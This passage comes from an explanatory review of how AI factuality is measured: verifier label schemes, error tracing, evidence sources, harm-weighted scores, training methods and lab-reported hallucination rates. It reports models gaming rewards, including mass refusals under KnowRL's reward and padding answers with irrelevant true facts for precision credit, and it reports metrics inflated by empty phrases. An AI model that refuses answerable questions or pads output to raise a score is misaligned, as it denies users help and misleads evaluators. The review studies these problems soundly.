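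Verdict datasets such as FEVER and AVeriTeC use more labels to try to separate the causes, but developers define the labels differently. *LLMpedia* (2026), which has a language model write an encyclopedia from memory, instructs its verifier to answer "refuted" only if the evidence contradicts a claim. If the evidence doesn't mention the subject, the verdict must be "insufficient". According to the paper, a verifier without this rule would count gaps in the evidence as errors and overstate the number of false claims.

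*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) takes the opposite approach and counts a substantive absence of evidence against a claim. Its "refute" label covers both that absence and contradiction, while "uncertain" is for claims on which relevant evidence exists but doesn't settle the matter. The claim that Verrano kept bees would be "insufficient" under *LLMpedia*'s rule but could be "refuted" under this one, even if both used the same encyclopedia. In ElementCheck's three-label scheme, Wang and colleagues use "not enough evidence" both when the search results leave part of a claim unverified and when they conflict.

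A verifier can also learn the wrong meaning of a label from its training examples. To create examples of insufficient evidence, developers can pair a claim with a fixed placeholder that means "no evidence", an unrelated passage, or a related passage that doesn't settle the claim. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained the same small model on versions of SciFact that differed only in this choice. They then tested the trained models on 54 hard examples for which people had confirmed that a related passage was insufficient.

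After training on placeholders, the model recognised placeholders perfectly but caught none of the 54 hard examples. It caught 22% of them after training on unrelated passages and 69% after training on closely related passages. After the easier kinds of training, the model wrongly marked most of the examples it missed as "supported". A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled the hard examples well without special training but lost this ability after training on placeholders alone. A high score on "not enough evidence" may therefore show only that a verifier can spot an empty field.

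### Tracing errors from the source to the verdict

To learn why a claim got its label, an evaluator has to record the steps that led to it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, November 2026) recorded these steps for 293 claims from AVeriTeC, FEVER and FEVER 2.0, a follow-up to FEVER with claims written to fool fact-checking systems. For each claim, a program searched a document collection and selected up to eight passages. A nine-billion-parameter language model judged the claim, and the program then applied rules to the model's answer. A rule could change the verdict to "not enough information" if, for instance, the model had not marked any passage as supporting it.

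The researchers checked every claim against a small collection of evidence and a full one. The small collections contained only evidence that annotators had marked, such as 46 passages for all the FEVER claims together, or the annotators' questions and answers for AVeriTeC. The full collections contained 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for AVeriTeC, 72,768 archived web documents.

In the small collections, a single search found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labelled supported or refuted, although it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of those 33 cases, the model itself gave no verdict. In the other 18, it gave a verdict but a rule overrode it, and ten of those verdicts were correct.

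In many of the 15 abstentions, the model seems to have applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators did. It did not reject the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film, even though a passage described it as science fiction. In four cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fake news site, but the model responded that the passages didn't address the event itself. In four others, it failed to take a further step, such as dividing two figures to check a percentage. The researchers sorted these cases into categories with help from Claude, an AI model. Nobody checked the categories independently, so they are only a rough guide.

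The most damaging rule reviewed claims about what somebody had said. It overrode ten verdicts, seven of them correct. A list of reporting verbs triggered the review, so the rule also applied to the claim that 35% of revenue goes to states, because "states" can be a verb. Another rule caught five cases in which the model's reasoning concluded that a claim was false but its verdict was "supported". The rule could only abstain, although the model's assessments of the passages pointed to the right answer. Together, the rules lowered the number of correct AVeriTeC verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100, but the final labels alone would have suggested that the model was overcautious.

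Other models abstain too. When ten models judged the same sets of passages, they each labeled between 8% and 38% of the 215 supported or refuted claims "not enough information". The smallest model had the lowest rate. The researchers didn't trace the evidence in this test, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

With the full collections, accuracy fell by 19 percentage points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC. The table shows where the system lost the evidence. It counts only errors on claims for which the annotators had marked evidence.

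| Errors on claims with marked evidence | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Search missed the evidence | 0 | 28 |
| Program dropped evidence when selecting passages | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict despite complete evidence | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The columns are not fully comparable. In the full AVeriTeC collections, the researchers could trace only the web pages that annotators had cited, so "complete evidence" there means that the model saw a passage from every cited page, though not necessarily the relevant one. All 37 errors in the first row also come from AVeriTeC, whose collections lacked at least one cited page for 60 of 99 claims.

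The fall on the two Wikipedia datasets came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". Errors on claims with marked evidence stayed at 27. The system got 49 of the 65 right with the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject, but only 14 with all of Wikipedia. In 48 of those 51 errors, it called the claim supported or refuted. The model may have treated loosely related passages as evidence, or Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed, but the researchers didn't check which.

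Letting an agent choose its own searches didn't solve the problem. The agent made about nine model calls per claim, but on 714 further Wikipedia claims it was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, a difference that could be due to chance. Small differences in this study mean little, because the model sometimes gave different verdicts to identical requests. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system. But the fall between the two collections is much larger than the variation between runs.

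### Changing the source or the verifier

A factuality score can depend more on the evidence source than on the model that wrote the text. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* compares a language model with five versions trained to be more factual. It checked the claims in the biographies they wrote against web search and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for every model that wrote full-length answers, including the original model, which fell from 35% to 14%. Two of the trained versions also moved from below the original model to above it in the ranking.

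Checking against Wikipedia found support for only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and for few that web search did not. Most of the additional claims it marked "unsupported" therefore had support elsewhere. The check used only the subject's own article, so it would mark a fact unsupported if that fact appeared only in the article on the person's employer.

VeriScore's figures of 97% accuracy on accepted claims and 65% on rejected ones come from an audit of 300 claims. Two of the researchers labelled the claims independently, using only the evidence they were shown. A claim that both confirmed as unsupported was not necessarily false, because the audit counted "cannot tell from evidence" as unsupported.

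The sample had roughly equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so these rates don't measure VeriScore's accuracy on ordinary text. The two annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims. They also judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims, an extraction error that no evidence source could correct.

Two verifiers can give different verdicts on a claim even when they use the same evidence. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines 2,000 claims by Reddit Answers, a search tool that writes answers from Reddit discussions. MiniCheck marked 28.8% of the claims unsupported and a language-model judge marked 11.0%, with only 8.7% failing both checks. These results do not establish the true rate, but both verifiers marked claims unsupported most often in answers about finance, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the percentages.

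### False claims that nothing contradicts

For some false claims, contradicting evidence doesn't exist. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the example of a claim that making the COVID-19 vaccine could kill half a million sharks. Reliable sources would probably have reported this if it were true, but since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish that vaccine production wouldn't kill the sharks. Fact-checkers refuted the claim by finding its false assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance obtained from sharks.

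Glockner and colleagues examined how two fact-checking organisations, PolitiFact and Snopes, had refuted 75 false or mostly false claims.

| Main way of refuting the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim directly | 20 |
| Evidence about the reasoning or source behind the claim | 35 |
| The claim came from an unreliable source, such as a satirical site | 14 |
| No trusted evidence supports the claim | 5 |
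| Expert statements alone | 1 |

For 49 of the 75 claims, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. One claim said that protests in the Netherlands were against COVID-19 measures, but they were about gas extraction. A report on the gas protests refutes the claim only if the reader knows that both refer to the same event. A verifier that receives just the text of the claim can't establish this, so it can justify at most a verdict of "not enough evidence". The abstentions over satirical sites in the error-tracing study show the same difficulty, except that the model had the information about the source and still didn't accept it as a refutation.

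Once a fact-checker publishes an article about a claim, contradicting evidence does exist, but a dataset that includes it leaks the verdict. Glockner and colleagues therefore count evidence as realistic only if it is sufficient to refute the claim and does not come from an existing fact-check. None of the ten datasets of real-world false claims in their survey met both requirements. Six other datasets did, but people or programs had made up or reworded their false claims for the purpose. Glockner and colleagues also found that models trained on MultiFC, a large collection of real claims, relied on leaked evidence. A year later, AVeriTeC banned the use of each claim's own fact-check as evidence, which only partly meets the second requirement.

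Text written by language models raises a similar problem, because no document discusses an event that a model has just invented. For *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had two language models write roughly 90 news stories from prompts with false details, such as a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts or the wrong date for a tennis final. They split the stories into claims by hand and checked the facts themselves. GPT-4o then judged 697 claims from its own stories, with and without Google search results.

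| GPT-4o's answer | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 49% | 69% |
| Right verdict with wrong reasoning | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong verdict | 5% | 13% |
| No verdict | 45% | 16% |

When given search results, GPT-4o abstained much less often but gave almost three times as many wrong verdicts. Of the 92 wrong verdicts, 55 followed irrelevant search results, 27 came from faulty reasoning and 10 followed searches that found nothing. The share of correct verdicts rose from 38% to 70% for false claims but fell from 87% to 67% for true claims.

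The search returned nothing for 114 claims, but GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Yao and colleagues suggest that their instructions encouraged such guesses by introducing a list of search results and then leaving it empty. GPT-4o was right 64 times, though its reasoning was wrong in six of those cases. These correct verdicts are weaker evidence of skill than they appear, because 76% of the 697 claims were false, and a model that called a claim false whenever the search found nothing would usually be right. In a collection of mostly true claims about little-reported events, the same approach would wrongly reject many claims. GPT-4o already had more trouble with local news. Without search, it made an error or gave no verdict on 80% of the claims from local stories, compared with 39% for national and international ones.

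### Incomplete and altered evidence

A search can also return documents that are incomplete or wrong. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) tested two small language models on 190 claims in each of four languages. Each claim came with a fact-checking article as evidence, and another model had removed any sentences that gave away the verdict. Shah then damaged the evidence in several ways, including deleting sentences, replacing them with unrelated ones, and changing details in the sentences most similar to the claim.

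With undamaged evidence, Llama 3.1 8B judged 80% of the English claims correctly, 71% of the German, 25% of the Greek and 18% of the Romanian. Machine-translating the claims into English raised accuracy to 64% for Greek and 51% for Romanian. Changing details in the evidence reduced accuracy the most. At the lower of two levels of damage, deleting the most relevant English sentences reduced accuracy to 56%, while changing details in them reduced it to 22%. At the higher level, changing details reduced it to 17%.

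Most of the claims were labelled "refuted" and none were labelled "supported", so accuracy mainly measures how often a model answered "refuted". The claims also differed between languages, which may explain part of the gap. If a changed detail removes the contradiction, "refuted" is no longer the right verdict on the altered evidence, but Shah still counted every other answer as an error, so a model marked wrong may have read the evidence correctly. The undamaged evidence was also unusually favourable. Glockner and colleagues would exclude an article written to refute a claim as leaked evidence, even with its verdict removed.

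### Ambiguous claims and wrong reference labels

Some claims have no clear verdict even when everyone reads the same document. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Each item has a statement, a document and a label. They merged contradicted and unsupported statements into one category where a dataset distinguished them. They had already removed many statements that made no sense on their own.

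Four large language models judged the items. The researchers then reviewed 344 items on which a model had disagreed with the label and three automatic judges had approved its reasoning. They concluded that the label was wrong for 117 items, that the model was wrong for 68, and that the other 159 were ambiguous. At least 16% of the collection therefore had a wrong or disputable label. The researchers sorted the ambiguous items by main cause:

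- Context (38%). The document is incomplete or indirect. For example, the statement gives a person's full name and the document doesn't.
- Language (30%). The wording is vague or has more than one reading.
- Knowledge (20%). The verdict depends on a fact outside the document, such as that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.
- Numbers (10%). The verdict depends on precision, such as whether 1,000 matches 1,000.3.

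After the researchers corrected wrong labels and removed ambiguous items, the number of unsupported items fell from about 870 to 693, while the number of supported items rose from about 870 to 897. "Unsupported" was therefore the less reliable label in this collection. A verifier that correctly accepts a reasonable paraphrase can be scored as wrong if the paraphrase was mislabeled as unsupported.

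The corrections also changed the ranking of the nine verifiers. MiniCheck's seven-billion-parameter version dropped from second place to fifth, behind three larger models it had previously beaten. The review method may have contributed to this, because an item was reviewed only if at least one of four large general models disagreed with its label. Any wrong labels that only a specialised verifier would have caught therefore stayed in the collection. The researchers also found the items hard to judge, and pairs of annotators initially agreed on only 52% of those they reviewed.

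### Support as a standard

Defenders of factual precision can reply that support by a named source is the only standard that anyone can check. Another evaluator can repeat the test with the same source, and a reader can look up the passage. The standard also suits tasks where an unsupported statement is a fault even if it is true. For example, a doctor reading an AI summary of a patient's records needs every statement to come from those records.

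Naming the source is a good defence of the "supported" label. In the audit of VeriScore, people agreed with nearly all of its "supported" verdicts. The defence is much weaker for "unsupported", because it doesn't make that verdict repeatable. In the error-tracing study, the system had the complete evidence for 33 claims and still reported that there was not enough. MiniCheck and the language-model judge disagreed about most of the Reddit claims that at least one of them rejected. An evaluator therefore also has to name the search method, the verifier and any rules applied afterwards.

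A reader can look up a contradiction just as they can look up support, so the fact that support can be checked is no reason to merge contradicted claims with unmentioned ones. Fact-checkers also investigate where a claim came from and publish what they find so that others can check it. But a reader can't look up an absence of evidence. An evaluator can show only that a particular search of a particular source on a particular date found nothing.

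A report is more informative if it lists contradicted and unmentioned claims separately. For a large evaluation, the evaluator could save the passages behind each verdict and have people sort a random sample of the rejected claims by cause. If most of the sampled claims were contradicted, the generator needs correcting. If most were rejected because the search missed a relevant passage or the verifier misjudged one, the evaluator should fix the search or the verifier before publishing a score.

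## Whether a higher factuality score means a more reliable model

Even if every verdict is correct, factual precision measures only the share of a text's claims that the source supports. A model can raise its score by leaving out difficult facts, refusing hard questions or adding true statements that nobody asked for. A wrong drug dose also lowers the score no more than a wrong publication date does.

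### Omissions and refusals

Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that names her parents and gives the start of her reign. It also explains that she lost her place in the line of succession after her father annulled his marriage to her mother, and that her half-brother Edward became king. The biography has high precision, but it never explains how Mary got back into the succession and became queen. F1@K wouldn't reliably catch this omission either.

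Precision doesn't measure how many claims a model makes or how often it refuses to answer, so models with the same precision can also differ in both. When Min and colleagues automatically scored biographies of 500 people, two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both had a precision of about 40%. Alpaca averaged 17 claims per biography and never refused, while Vicuna averaged 46 claims but refused 9% of the requests.

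Refusals can raise a model's score even when it gives fewer correct answers. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, an October 2026 study by Amatya, Setty and colleagues, tested a published model trained with a method called KnowRL on 500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Training raised the model's accuracy on the questions it answered from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it refused 93% of the questions after training, up from 10%, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

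KnowRL's reward helps to explain why a model might learn to refuse. During training, a correct answer earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 1 and a refusal earns 1. If p is the model's chance of being right, the expected reward for answering is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

This is less than the 1 point for a refusal when p is below two thirds. Four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs ended with the model refusing at least 97% of questions. A fifth run, which followed the original paper's procedure more closely, ended with almost no refusals, so the incentive doesn't always lead to frequent refusals. A hospital may want a cautious model, but the model's users need to know how often it will decline to answer.

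### Weighting claims by harm

*VetScore*, published in August 2026, gives more weight to claims that could do more harm. A language model rates each claim in an answer to a veterinary question from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The rating assumes that the claim is wrong and that a vet acts on it. The language model also checks whether the excerpts cited in the answer support the claim. The score is

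score = 1 − Σ wᵢᵖ(1 − vᵢ) / Σ wᵢᵖ

where wᵢ is the harm rating of claim i, and vᵢ is 1 if the excerpts support the claim and 0 if they don't. The exponent p is 2.426. With this value, if a text contains equal numbers of claims at all five levels, the claims rated 5 have half of the total weight.

Suppose an answer makes four claims: the dose of a drug (rated 5), how often to give it (4), how it works (2) and the year of a study (1). If one claim lacks support, plain precision is 75%, whichever claim it is. The weighted score is 99% if the unsupported claim is the year and 42% if it is the dose.

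It is harder to judge how much harm a claim could do than whether the excerpts support it. When veterinary students and practitioners labelled 4,986 claims, their agreement was 0.46 on harm and 0.62 on support, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The weighting also had limited benefit. The researchers used the experts' labels to calculate a weighted score for each passage, then measured how closely the automatic scores correlated with it. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the correlation was 0.76 with harm weights and 0.77 without them. The weights clearly helped only when the researchers added up the unsupported harm in each passage without dividing by the total weight (0.74 with weights, 0.67 without). Harm weights may therefore be more useful for finding dangerous passages than for comparing percentages.

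No expert rated a passage as a whole, so it is unclear whether vets would agree with the combined scores. *VetScore* also doesn't penalise omissions, so an answer loses no points for failing to mention a fatal drug interaction.

### Five training methods on one benchmark

Developers can use a factuality score to train a model as well as to test it. Amatya and colleagues examined whether five such methods make a model more factual:

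- FLAME ranks the model's own answers by factual precision and trains it to prefer the higher-ranked ones.
- FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable, based on SAFE's verdicts.
- KnowRL rewards correct short answers, refusals and supported facts in the model's reasoning.
- FactGRPO rewards long answers for claims that VeriScore accepts.
- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer to a question, adds this estimate to the prompt, and rewards correct answers and appropriate refusals.

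The researchers first tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setting, and none reproduced in full. FLAME again produced more factual biographies than standard training, with a FActScore of 54.2% against 51.6%. The original paper also found no loss of helpfulness, with a judge preferring FLAME's answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons, but in the reproduction this fell to 37.7%. FactAlign's published model improved on its starting point, but a version the researchers trained themselves, without some of the original data, got worse.

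They then applied all five methods to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave each version the same four tests. Two tests used VeriScore to grade long answers. One had about 490 biographies, and the other had about 250 answers to factual requests from a set called Alpaca-Fact. The other two tests used short questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA. In the table, the relevance filter stops a supported claim from earning credit if it doesn't address the prompt.

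| Version of the model | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision with relevance filter | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 23.1% |
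| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 17.0% |

No method made the model substantially more factual on any of the four tests. Only two gains were statistically significant, both on biographies with the relevance filter. FactGRPO raised F1@20 from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain was no longer significant with K set to 23 instead of 20.

The other gain was FAITH's precision, the highest in the table. FAITH was trained on short answers, and its biographies averaged three words and 0.4 supported claims. Their F1@20 was only 0.036.

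FAITH's results also depend on how the evaluator treats answers that contain no claims. Amatya and colleagues gave these answers a precision of zero, so FAITH scored 10.1% on Alpaca-Fact, by far the lowest result. If they had excluded them, FAITH would have scored 78.1%, by far the highest.

The reproduction was much smaller in scale than the original studies. Amatya and colleagues trained small adapters, which are weights added to an unchanged model, and trained each version only once. FactGRPO had 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number. The results show that these smaller-scale versions don't help much, but full-scale training might.

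*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Meta that Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO. The Meta team trained all the weights of the same model and reported much larger gains. Precision averaged over six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 54.4% of comparisons, so the training doesn't seem to have made the answers less helpful.

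But Chen and colleagues didn't have people check these results. They also used VeriScore both to train the model and to test it, though with a different language model inside it each time, so part of the gain may come from learning what VeriScore accepts. The two studies' percentages aren't directly comparable, since the original model scored 25.9% on biographies in Chen and colleagues' tests and about 35% in the reproduction. A full-scale independent run, with people checking a sample of the claims, would be the best way to settle the disagreement.

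### Rewards for irrelevant facts

Chen and colleagues knew that a model could exploit a reward for supported claims. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It said that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high precision, but it hardly addressed the question.

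They therefore added a term for relevance. For an answer with T claims, S of them supported, the reward is

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × 1[a judge prefers the answer]

The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. The last term is μ if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. In the main version of the method, λ is 0 and μ is 0.1.

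Even with these weights, a model can raise its score by adding irrelevant facts. Suppose a model describes Tilda Verrano in ten claims, seven of them supported. The first term is 7/11, or 0.64. If the model adds ten true facts about mosses in general, the term rises to 17/21, or 0.81. This increase of 0.17 is more than the 0.1 that the answer could lose for being less relevant.

Amatya and colleagues found answers of this kind when they first trained the model without the relevance term. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 out of a maximum of 1 on the first term. A second run with the relevance term produced similar results, and answers with more irrelevant facts still tended to get a higher reward.

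This doesn't show that the reward caused the irrelevant facts in the second run. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one, but the share was at least as high for the other methods that wrote long answers. Language models often write such material anyway, and a precision score gives them credit for it.

The relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, excluding FAITH's very short answers. It also changed the ranking on Alpaca-Fact. FactGRPO had the highest precision before filtering (62.4%, compared with 61.8% for the original model) but was behind the original afterward (47.1%, compared with 49.1%). Neither difference is large enough to show that one model is better.

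A language model decided which claims were relevant, and it was too strict. Where two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The true drops in precision are therefore probably smaller than measured.

Chen and colleagues' experiments show how far precision and usefulness can diverge. They trained the model with different versions of the reward and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

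| What the reward measured | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail and relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| The same, with more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. It also made many more supported claims than the original model, so it would probably have scored higher on F1@K too. The researchers read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

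A high win rate does not guarantee accuracy either. GPT-4o preferred answers from QwQ 32B, a model trained to reason step by step, over answers from Qwen 2.5 32B in 68% of comparisons. But QwQ's precision was only 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for Qwen. An evaluator needs both measures because a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

### Tests of the metrics themselves

Some factuality metrics respond to text that contains no facts. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that score a summary against its source document. They found word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and used them to build the phrase "the document discusses".

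Replacing a summary with this phrase, or with a sentence saying the summary was accurate, raised the average score by more than 0.2 on four of the metrics, including MiniCheck. Adding the phrases to the end of a summary raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a real error. In one example, chosen for its large effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Adding a random sentence from the source to an inaccurate summary also raised most metrics' scores, even though the error was still there.

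These tricks mostly did not work on GPT-4o-mini when it was instructed to rate a summary's consistency with its source. But it sometimes relied on information from its training instead of the source. It rated a summary that contradicted the source above one that matched it in 0.2% of cases when the source was accurate, and in about 3% when Ramprasad and Wallace had altered the source to contradict well-known facts. This would matter most when the source is fiction, reports a recent change or contains mistakes.

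*Can We Trust the Judges?*, published in September 2026, tested whether scores fall as answers contain more errors. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 questions with reference answers and had a language model write five versions of each answer, from a correct paraphrase to one with most of its important facts changed. They then compared a language model that judged the whole answer against the reference with a program that split both texts into claims and compared the claims.

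The researchers measured how well each method ranked the five versions, where −1 means the score always fell as errors increased. The claim-based methods ranged from −0.94 to −0.96, and the judges from −0.70 to −0.86. Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in both approaches, reached −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it split the text into claims and a smaller model compared them. The experiments date from 2025, so current judges may do better.

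The test also favours methods that count claims, because each version has more changed facts than the one before. One question was "Who did the United States win its independence from?" The first three altered versions contain wrong dates and other false details but still refer to British rule, and only the last changes this to Spanish rule. A steadily falling score correctly reflects the number of errors, but someone who wanted only the answer would care far more about the last change than the others.

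A metric can pass this test and still reward padding, because Gharsallah and colleagues didn't add empty phrases or irrelevant facts. A developer who wants to use a metric as a training reward should test for those separately.

### Figures from the laboratories

AI companies often summarise their models' factual errors in a single number. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported that the published figure changed to 2% that afternoon and was back at 4.2% by the next evening. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was 66% lower than Sol's under the original figures and 79% lower under the temporary ones.

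OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and test set-up. That variation is large compared with the 4.2% rate. According to the announcement, its scores were the best achieved at any level of reasoning effort, so they may not match what most people get from ChatGPT.

The figure comes from an internal OpenAI test. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card, the technical report published with the model, gives barely any details about this test and omits even the number of items. The rate's margin of error depends on that number. It would be about 1.8 percentage points with 500 independent items and about 0.6 with 5,000.

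Comparisons with older models also need care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those published at launch.

A hallucination rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per response. According to the website Aigazine, OpenAI found that 0.8% of claims by an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error.

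Some announcements give only relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's statement that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance. A doctor deciding whether to rely on the model also needs the absolute rate, because the same reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

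Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, reports "factual hallucinations" and "input hallucinations" separately, along with tests of how the model handles false premises. Separate figures are more useful than one combined rate because a model can improve on one kind of error but not on another.

### What to report with a score

Amatya and colleagues recommend that future comparisons use a common evaluation and publish claim counts, refusal rates and scores that account for relevance. The table shows what a fuller report might contain, using invented figures for a model that writes biographies.

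| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts and refusals | 500 prompts, of which the model refused 40 (8%) |
| Evidence source | English Wikipedia, as of November 1, 2026 |
| Claims | 11,500, or 25 per answer, after removing duplicates |
| Relevance | 10,350 claims (90%) addressed the prompt |
| Verdicts on relevant claims | 84% supported, 4% contradicted, 12% not found |
| Omissions | Answers covered 52% of a list of essential facts |
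| Serious errors | 3% of answers contained an error that could cause harm |
| Verifier error | On human-labelled claims, the verifier accepted 95% of supported claims and rejected 85% of unsupported ones |

With these figures, a reader can recalculate the score in several ways. Claims that are both supported and relevant make up 84% of the relevant claims but only about 76% of all claims. Correcting the 84% for verifier error gives about 86%. The report should also state how it treats answers with no claims, since changing that treatment moved FAITH from last place to first.

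It helps to run the whole evaluation more than once. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. If two models' scores differ by no more than one model's scores differ between runs, evaluators should report the models as tied.

Companies that revise a score should also state what changed in the test, so that researchers can interpret the new number. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, called for this, though he told Forlini that it was normal for scores to shift shortly before a launch.
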